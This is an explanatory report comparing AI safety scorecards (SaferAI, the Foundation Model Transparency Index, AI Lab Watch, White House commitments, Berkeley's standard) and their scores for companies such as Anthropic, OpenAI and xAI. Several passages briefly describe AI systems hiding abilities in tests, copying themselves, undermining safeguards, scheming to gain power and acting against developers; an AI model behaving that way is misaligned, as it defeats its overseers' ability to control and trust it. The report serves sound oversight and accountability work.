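Most of the companies SaferAI rated had set thresholds without first stating a risk tolerance. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports SaferAI's July 2025 scores for five companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta scored between 36% and 47% for turning a risk tolerance into thresholds and safeguards, but no more than 10% on either of the two criteria for quantifying that tolerance. xAI scored 75% and 50% on those two criteria, but only 18% for thresholds and safeguards. None of the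 five received credit for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to accept.

Without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold is strict or lax. A threshold is also of little use if nothing happens when a model crosses it. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

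For each criterion, SaferAI has a checklist of things the framework should contain. A scorer compares the framework with the checklist and chooses one of seven marks:

| Mark | How the framework addresses the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not at all |
| 10% | A bare mention, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly, with little information |
| 50% | Moderately, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well, with minor gaps |
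| 90% | Excellently and comprehensively |
| 100% | To the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think it takes more precision to distinguish a bare mention from no mention than to tell middling answers apart.

Discretionary wording scores lower than a firm promise, so Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Companies can meet some criteria in more than one way. For example, a company that does not commit to rigorous testing of its own can still get full marks if it commits to having outsiders do it.

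One researcher gave the first scores for identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, covering 65 criteria for each of twelve companies, to check the reasoning and make sure the team had treated all companies alike. The team published more than 100,000 words explaining each score, with quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

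### From a framework's wording to a score

SaferAI uses two criteria to score how a framework covers known risks. One is how well the company includes the risks described in the research literature, and the other is whether it justifies leaving any out. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists equal SaferAI weights for the two.

Google DeepMind is the only company whose framework covers all four areas that SaferAI looks for: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that automates AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI divides the risk from autonomous AI more finely, separately tracking whether a model can work alone for long periods, copy itself, hide its abilities in tests or undermine safeguards.

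The companies differ more in how they justify exclusions. OpenAI lists conditions a risk must meet before the company tracks it, including that it is plausible, measurable and severe, but does not explain which condition each excluded risk fails to meet. Google DeepMind scored no more than 10% on this criterion.

Stelling and colleagues report 63% for OpenAI and 43% for Google DeepMind, the two highest scores in this area. Neither number is one of the seven possible marks, so both are probably averages of the two criteria. The most likely marks are

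OpenAI: (75 + 50) / 2 = 62.5, rounded to 63%

Google DeepMind: (75 + 10) / 2 = 42.5, rounded to 43%.

If so, the two companies did equally well on coverage, and OpenAI led only because it justified its exclusions better. The two criteria make up 40% of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the overall score, so each is worth 5% overall. OpenAI's 40-point lead on justifying exclusions would add two points to its overall score.

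The same criterion shows how much the scorer's judgement matters. Cohere leaves out radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because it considers the research on their likelihood immature. Meta, like OpenAI, publishes conditions for including a risk. Yet neither Cohere nor Meta scored above 10%. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, did. Another scorer could reasonably have given Cohere 25% for at least stating its reason openly.

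One governance criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive responsible for risk. Anthropic describes a similar position in detail and received 75%. Microsoft mentions a related role without giving details and received 25%. The median score was 0%.

### Results for twelve companies

A company's overall score is the plain average of its four dimensions. For Anthropic, this is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, rounded to 34%.

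| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
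| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| *Peer ceiling* | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic and OpenAI score well ahead of the others, but Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI means little. Raising OpenAI from 50% to 75% on a single criterion worth 5% of the total would add 1.25 points to its score and put it first.

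The order also depends on the weight given to governance. Without that dimension, OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%. G42 would fall from 24% to 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at 23%. Stelling and colleagues weight the dimensions equally, which is simple and transparent, but someone who cared most about technical safeguards could use the same scores to defend a different ranking.

All twelve frameworks share some weaknesses. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, and none scored as much as 25% for defining its risk tolerance. Companies tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, most companies describe research they hope to do instead of safeguards they will use.

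Only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios of how a risk could turn into harm. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model automatically breaks into a well-secured, up-to-date company network, for example to demand a ransom. Meta links such scenarios to the abilities a model would need, so its testers know what specifically to look for. Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies, but none of them publishes estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios are.

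Few companies arrange for independent checks on safety decisions. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto. Several companies also judge risk relative to what competitors do. If each company relaxes its rules because another has done so, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

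### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues calculate the "peer ceiling" in the last row of the table by taking the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and applying the usual weights. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They see this as evidence that companies could do much better by adopting measures that a rival already has in place.

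The gap between the ceiling (75%) and the median (20%) is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while some methods of risk analysis do not exist yet. Companies do not need a scientific advance to appoint a risk officer or involve auditors. The ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is 39%, so even the best existing passages would not meet most of SaferAI's expectations.

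The comparison between dimensions is less certain than it looks, because a different researcher gave the first scores for governance. If that researcher was more generous, the governance ceiling would be too high, and the two reviewers might not have noticed, since they checked mainly for consistency between companies. The ceiling also uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so some of those scores will be high only because a scorer was generous. It still supports the modest conclusion that, on most criteria, at least one company has committed to more than the typical company has.

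### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, with a framework that SaferAI had helped write. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote but do not say how much SaferAI contributed or whether the people who helped also scored the framework.

G42 had an advantage even if the scorers were perfectly fair. SaferAI would naturally recommend what it considers good risk management to a company that asked for help, so G42's high score may show only that it followed the advice. That could still be a real improvement if the advice was good and G42 acts on what it wrote. But the score is not independent evidence of G42's quality, because SaferAI set the standard, helped G42 meet it and then judged the outcome.

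Readers can check the published reasons for G42's scores against its framework. They can also leave G42 out of the ranking without changing the order of the other eleven companies.

### From all public documents to frameworks alone

SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024, grading companies out of 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about the method, noted that all the companies were still far from the "strong" level, which began above 4. Chow (2024), reporting for TIME, identified xAI as the worst performer.

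For that edition, SaferAI read all the companies' public documents, including model cards and research papers. In July 2025, it published new ratings based only on the frameworks, which it scored from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

SaferAI made the change partly because a model card or paper may describe something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of risks. Its framework does not mention the practice, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company still does it. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 0% on this part of risk identification. Large companies also publish more, so rating everything they publish could favour them over smaller ones.

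The new method hurt Google DeepMind most visibly. It ranked second in October 2024, fell behind OpenAI in July 2025, and is fifth in the paper, just below Meta. Campos explained that Google does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies. Under the new method, research no longer counted and weak commitments mattered more. Google DeepMind's governance score of 12% was especially damaging, since it would have come fourth with the median score of 20%.

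Anthropic's score also fell between the two editions, although the company still ranked first. The narrower scope cannot explain all these changes, because the companies were also rewriting their frameworks during that time. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company issued version 2.0 less than two weeks after the first ratings and version 2.1 the following March.

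### When a company rewrites its framework

SaferAI's scores can change considerably within a few months. The table compares five companies in July 2025 with the later scores in the paper.

| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, paper | Identification, July 2025 | Identification, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 27% | 32% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 33% | 23% |
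| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 5% | 22% |

The overall scores barely changed, but scores on individual dimensions changed more. xAI gained 17 points for risk identification and lost about 25 points across the other three dimensions combined. Its score for risk modelling rose from almost nothing in July to 31% in the paper, the second-highest mark, because its framework now included concrete scenarios.

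More importantly, the draft framework scored in July had specific capability thresholds, which xAI left out of the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released that July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. Outsiders could see that a limit had disappeared only because xAI had once written it down, which shows why Stelling and colleagues value specific numbers. The overall decline of two points gives readers little indication that xAI removed the thresholds.

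Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clearly justifying the change. They recommend change logs so that outsiders can tell whether a company is making a sensible correction or backing away from a commitment. They also rescored companies that changed their frameworks during the assessment, so the score changes in the table partly reflect new texts. Some changes could also reflect the raters changing their minds about the same text.

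Anthropic's 34% applies to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company replaced it with version 3 in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The current policy has sections on regular risk reports and external review of them, and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to restore the pause commitments that version 3 weakened. On SaferAI's criteria, a weaker promise to pause should lower the score, while stronger external review could raise it. Readers therefore cannot use the 34% to compare the current policy with OpenAI's.

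### Taking companies at their word

SaferAI does not judge how good a commitment is or whether the company keeps it, so a company could promise external audits, choose auditors with too little expertise or independence, and still get credit for the promise. To detect this, SaferAI would need internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work.

Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may also be more careful than its framework suggests, but argue that it should document those extra precautions publicly. To them, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a reasonable way to judge a document meant to let outsiders hold a company to account, but it is weaker evidence of how the company behaves.

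California's SB 53 may make the problem worse. The state can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, so every precise promise creates a legal risk. Fines encourage companies to keep their commitments, but they also give lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. A company that replaced a firm promise with a flexible one might get a lower rating from SaferAI even if its practices stayed the same. Keeping the firm promise would make the company more accountable, at a small legal risk.

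## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they tell the public about their flagship foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many uses), while SaferAI scores them on what they promise to do. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the index at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). In the latest edition, from December 2025, IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, more than twice as many as any frontier developer.

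### One hundred yes-or-no indicators

Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit. To earn the point for training compute, for example, a company must state how many computing operations the final training run took and how it measured them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) groups the indicators into three domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Main topics |
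|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, data workers, computing power, energy and water, cost |
| Model | 30 | Size and design, access, abilities, risks, safeguards, release |
| Downstream | 36 | Who uses the model and for what, usage rules, monitoring, accountability |

About a fifth of the indicators relate directly to catastrophic risk. Ten cover risks and safeguards: which dangers the company considered, what its tests found, which outsiders tested the model, whether the safeguards worked and how the company prevents theft of the model. Seven cover monitoring after release, including rewards for finding flaws, reports of misuse and legal protection for outside researchers. Four more cover risk thresholds, oversight bodies, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments.

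Most upstream indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk. Training data sources matter for copyright, data workers' pay for labour rights, and energy and water use for the environment. Computing power is a partial exception because laws such as California's SB 53 use it to decide which models to regulate. All indicators count equally, so publishing its water use raises a company's score as much as publishing the level of risk at which it would not release a model.

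A company can also earn some points by admitting it does not do something. Under the scoring rules in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a company earns the point for risk thresholds if it explains them or states that it has none. The same applies to rewards for finding flaws and to outside testing before release. This makes sense for a transparency index, since the public learns something either way, but it means the total is not a count of good practices.

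### The December 2025 edition

The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report on their own model, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024. The team wrote reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI, and left the remaining ten unscored. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Apple were among those that declined, and Z.ai did not reply. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

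Two researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a week to make an initial response, and many corrected or added to their disclosures. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average at this stage, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

The last column of the table is the total for the 17 indicators on risks, safeguards and monitoring, calculated from the percentages Wan and colleagues give for each topic.

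| Company | Model | Score | Who wrote the report | Risks, safeguards and monitoring (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company | 16 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company | 10 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Index team | 11 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company | 6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company | 9 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company | 12 |
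| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Index team | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company | 3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Index team | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Index team | 4 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Index team | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Index team | 0 |

One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe flagship models that the companies and the team chose in May 2025. All the frontier developers have since released newer models. Citations to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refer to the 2025 edition, which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more disclosure about training data, because the EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary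 of that data.

### The fall from 58 to 40

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's announcement, presents this as a decline in openness, while noting that the criteria had changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some also became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying that its model could generate text, but now it has to list the abilities it trained for in the later stages of development.

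The set of companies changed too. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22 points, and several companies from 2024 dropped out. The nine companies in both editions lost only five or six points on average, about a third of the fall in the overall average. Some of their individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

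The 2024 average was also unusually high. For that edition, the team asked companies for the first time to write their own reports, and the companies disclosed new information in them on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Fewer companies took part in 2025, so the Index benefited less from these disclosures.

The information that particular companies stopped disclosing is better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but no provider in 2025. It also gave much less detail about how it enforces its usage rules for o3 than it had for GPT-4. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had described the behaviours it restricted in Llama 2.

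### Which companies score above average

Wan and colleagues found higher scores in four overlapping groups: companies that sell mainly to other businesses, open developers (those that let anyone download their model's weights), companies that wrote their own reports, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for much of the difference. The table gives the averages with and without these three.

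| Group | Group average | Other companies | Group without the top three | Other companies without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell mainly to businesses | 68 | 29 | 39 | 29 |
| Open developers | 50 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrote their own report | 54 | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Signed the EU code | 45 | 34 | 32 | 26 |

Without the three top-scoring companies, open developers no longer have an advantage. Amazon is then the only company in the business group, so its score of 39 is weak evidence about business sellers in general. Wan and colleagues also doubt that the EU code affected these scores much, since the code came out while they were working on the edition. They count xAI as a signatory, although it signed only part of the code.

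Writing its own report makes the clearest difference to a company's score, partly because the company can include facts that outsiders could not find. On 59% of the upstream indicators, the only companies to score had written their own reports. Researchers can also miss published information. The team used an AI agent to search for material on the six companies that sent no report, and it found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company.

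Companies that write reports may also be more open to begin with. On six indicators that depend on something public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use, they averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others. That gap is much smaller than the one in total scores, which suggests that writing a report also raises a company's score. Anthropic might therefore have scored higher if it had written its own report, although it responded at length to the team's draft.

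### Why the large companies land in the middle

Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They scored between 31 and 46, while the other eight companies ranged from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that major companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

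The clustering is unlikely to be pure chance. If the 13 places were assigned at random, five companies chosen in advance would all fall within six consecutive places, as these five did, only about 3% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Wan and colleagues could see the scores when they chose which groups to discuss.

The part of the explanation about gains fits the top-ranked companies well. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products and so have reason to ask how the developer made it. IBM also uses its result in marketing. *Granite trust, safety and security* advertises the top ranking to customers, and IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* points out the company's 23-point lead over the runner-up. But Amazon also counts as a business seller and scored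 only 39. OpenAI and Anthropic have many business customers too, although Wan and colleagues class them as hybrids because they also offer a consumer app.

The results give less support to the idea that large companies avoid low scores. Meta's score almost halved and OpenAI's fell by 14 points, even though both wrote their own reports. xAI and Alibaba, both prominent and well-resourced, scored poorly. Microsoft, another member of the Forum, avoided a low score by declining to take part.

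The scores by topic suggest a simpler explanation, that companies disclose what is easy to share and withhold what could hurt them. A company that does this will score near the middle without aiming to. Anthropic earned only 3 of the 34 upstream points but 43 of the other 66. Details of training data could help plaintiffs in copyright cases, and details of computing power could help competitors. Google gave trade secrets and reverse engineering among its reasons for withholding such information, and Anthropic described the information behind 27 indicators as proprietary. By contrast, companies already publish usage rules for their customers.

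The five companies also differ more on safety than in their total scores. On the 17 indicators for risks, safeguards and monitoring, OpenAI earned 12 points, Anthropic 11, Amazon 9, Google 6 and Meta 3. A shared wish to avoid the bottom of the ranking would not explain why OpenAI scored four times as high as Meta. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation across the Index comes from each company's own choices.

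### What IBM's 95 points say about safety

IBM's score shows that outsiders can examine its work unusually closely. The company earned all 34 upstream points. Its report names the companies that license data to it and puts the cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at about $10 million. An outside auditor has had access to the training data. IBM also tells security researchers how to report flaws and promises not to take legal action against those who act in good faith.

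The score depends little on whether a company prepares for catastrophe, as IBM's disclosures show. IBM lists seven risks it considered: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. It does not list biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company earns the point by listing all the risks it considered, even if it failed to consider the most serious ones.

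IBM earned another point for its release threshold. A model must average at least 0.8 across the seven risks on AttaQ, a safety test that IBM developed, or IBM will delay the release. Granite 3.0's published scores average

(0.85 + 0.87 + 0.85 + 0.86 + 0.86 + 0.84 + 0.81) / 7 = 0.85.

This is a clear rule that outsiders can check, and many safety frameworks lack one. But an average can hide a serious weakness. A model that scored 0.2 on harmful information and 0.9 on the other six risks would still average 0.8 and pass.

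IBM earned some of its other points more for an explanation than for a safeguard. Wan and colleagues list IBM as one of three companies that published evidence of how well their safeguards work, but IBM reported that it did not measure risk before adding them. The scorers accepted its explanation that the same tests could not be run on the unfinished model. IBM also earned the point for preventing theft by describing the access controls it uses before release, although anyone can download the weights afterward.

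These choices may be reasonable for IBM. It trained Granite 3.0 8B, the model many of its answers describe, with 5.66 × 10^23 computing operations, about 177 times fewer than the SB 53 threshold. A small model far from the capability frontier probably needs less protection against catastrophic misuse. But the scoring rules are no stricter for more capable models, so a frontier developer could earn the same points with the same seven risks.

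Stanford's centre has partnerships with both IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues say the partnerships did not affect the results, and readers can compare each published answer with the rule for that point. Any favouritism would be easiest to hide in judgement calls, such as accepting IBM's explanation about its safeguards, but a few such calls could not account for IBM's 23-point lead.

A single point can also mislead readers who compare companies. IBM earned the point for outside testing before release by naming two security firms, stating that it pays them and explaining who receives the results. The published percentages imply that Anthropic and OpenAI did not earn this point, although both earned the one for naming the parties they hire to evaluate risks. A company earns the point for testing before release by disclosing the terms and any payments, however limited or thorough the testing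 was.

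## Three smaller scorecards of safety practice

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch graded seven companies on what they were doing to prevent the catastrophic dangers missing from IBM's list of risks. A second assessment checks companies against promises they made to the White House, and a third, from the University of California, Berkeley, compares them with existing general standards for managing risk.

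### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched the scorecard in April 2024 and described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unfunded, unaffiliated and the work of one person. He later replaced it with a second version whose content was entirely new. Stein-Perlman has not maintained the site since September 2025, so the scores are now a historical record. The AI Safety Index has used the site's tracker of companies' safety research.

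Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies could take, collected public information on whether companies were taking them, and grouped the results into seven categories. The table gives the scores from AI Lab Watch (2025) for 13 July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
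| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
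| **Overall** | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to prepare to catch such models, especially when using them internally. For extreme security, a company had to prepare to protect its model weights and code from the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research.

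The weights reflect how important a category was for safety at the time and how much the available evidence revealed about it. A low weight can therefore mean that outsiders could see little, even if the subject mattered a great deal. Anthropic's overall score was

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 27.5,

or 27% on the site, which worked from unrounded figures. Risk assessment and safety research supplied 21.4 of those points. The three categories on safeguards (scheming, misuse and security) carry 45% of the weight, but Anthropic earned only 2.4 of the 45 points available there. Google DeepMind earned 2.8 and OpenAI 1.0. The leading companies got most of their credit for looking for dangers and studying them, and very little for being ready to contain them.

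Much of that shortfall concerns future models. Stein-Perlman asked whether companies were preparing for systems that could enable a catastrophe or scheme effectively. A score near zero means that Stein-Perlman saw almost no public sign of such preparation, not that the company's products were already that dangerous in July 2025.

The weights had little effect on the ranking. With equal weights, the overall scores would be 26%, 20%, 15%, 4%, 4%, 3% and 1%, in the same order as in the table, except that Meta and xAI would tie. The scores for individual actions are a bigger source of doubt. AI Lab Watch called both these scores and the weights "largely judgment calls", and Stein-Perlman endorsed the words more than the numbers.

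When the second version came out, a reader commenting on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its author did not feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Another reader called the percentages guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. SaferAI at least defines each of its marks in words. Google DeepMind's 8% for scheming cannot mean that it had removed 8% of the risk, and there are no marks from a second scorer to show how far another expert would have disagreed. The numbers support a rough division between three companies that were doing some of this work and four that were doing very little, but the gap between Meta's 5% and xAI's 3% is too small to interpret.

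Stein-Perlman also kept a list of companies' promises, separate from the scorecard. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, Stein-Perlman argued that when a company identifies a good action, it should generally announce it and then show that it is carrying it out.

### Promises to the White House

Many of the companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House had difficulty showing that they had kept them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen companies had kept its commitments.

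Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the original text. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the passage required. They did not consider leaks, press reports, or anything published after 31 December 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple last with four.

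| Signed | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, NVIDIA 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives an average of 52%, and one passage puts Palantir and Scale AI at 37% each. The table uses the scores from the paper's indicator-by-indicator results, which are consistent with the 53% average.

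### Early and late signers

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 24 points higher on average than those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months between signing and the end of evidence collection, while Apple, which signed later, had only about five. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that extra time explains the gap between the first two groups, and suggest that the July signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

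The date of signing seems to matter less than the kind of company that signed. Inflection signed in the first round but scored no higher than the weakest second-round signers. The other six first-round signers took the top six places, with an average score of 74%, and were the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when the scoring closed.

Forum membership itself also earned points. The scorers cited it as evidence for two indicators, sharing information with other companies and belonging to a body that circulates information on risks. Leaving out those indicators would narrow the gap between members and non-members only from 34 points to about 30.

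### The weakest commitments

| Commitment | Indicators | Average | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | 3 | 23% | Palantir |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | None |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
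| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Google |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Anthropic |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 14 companies |

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, and most scored zero. Palantir's full marks are doubtful because, according to the paper's text, no company received full marks and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. If Palantir scored zero, the average would be 17%, which matches the figure in the abstract.

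A low score on security is also the hardest to interpret, because describing defences in detail could help an attacker and some signatories barely develop models. Wang and colleagues accept both points but note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because a company that offers such rewards wants researchers to know about them. Half of the sixteen companies earned no points. Salesforce counted its existing programme towards the commitment, but the scorers did not award the point because Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

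Companies scored about as badly on red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for covering all the risks named in the commitment, which include weapons, cyberattacks, a model copying itself, and bias. Amazon described repeated tests for safety, privacy and fairness but did not get the point because the scorers found no evidence that it had tested for self-copying or for the effects of letting a model use tools. The scorers mentioned neither of these when explaining Anthropic's point, although elsewhere they credited the company with reporting tests for self-copying.

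The average for watermarking is high partly because the commitment covers audio and images, and companies that made models for neither, such as Anthropic, automatically received all four points. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average across all companies would fall from 53% to 47%, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft would still lead in the same order.

### How far the scores show that companies kept their promises

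Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 76%, compared with 89% agreement for the transparency index. Two people answering at random, with the same share of yes answers as the final scores, would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the White House's vague wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, includes advancing privacy and protecting children but doesn't define what would be enough.

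In such cases, the scorers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point on children for working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point therefore shows only that a company did something it had promised, which may not have been enough.

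Missing points are also ambiguous, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have fulfilled the other seven without disclosing it and still scored badly. The commitments' original scope was also narrow. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful overall than any then available, and the September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's best. Wang and colleagues judged each company by its flagship model at the end of 2024.

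The larger difficulty with treating these scores as evidence of caution is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. All sixteen earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, under agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. That point is better evidence of effort, because the companies gave an outsider access they could have withheld.

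Wang and colleagues want future commitments to state what would count as fulfilling them, to reflect each company's role in the industry and to require public reports, perhaps six months after signing. They single out a page on which Anthropic listed its actions alongside its commitments, but note that such a page does not prove the actions were sufficient.

### Berkeley's comparison with a general standard

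In April 2026, UC Berkeley published an assessment of how well Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta followed high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. eWeek reports that the four companies followed them to varying degrees, and that UC Berkeley called for stronger documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and managing models after release.

The standard was probably Berkeley's own *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which covers the same class of systems. For companies that develop general-purpose models, the profile adapts the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk. The US framework goes beyond preventing catastrophe and includes fairness, privacy and accountability among its principles.

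In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, published by Tech Policy Press, Berkeley's researchers argued that governments should make such standards mandatory for developers and give regulators the power and resources to enforce them. Practices written with regulation in mind could show how much a company would have to change if they became law.

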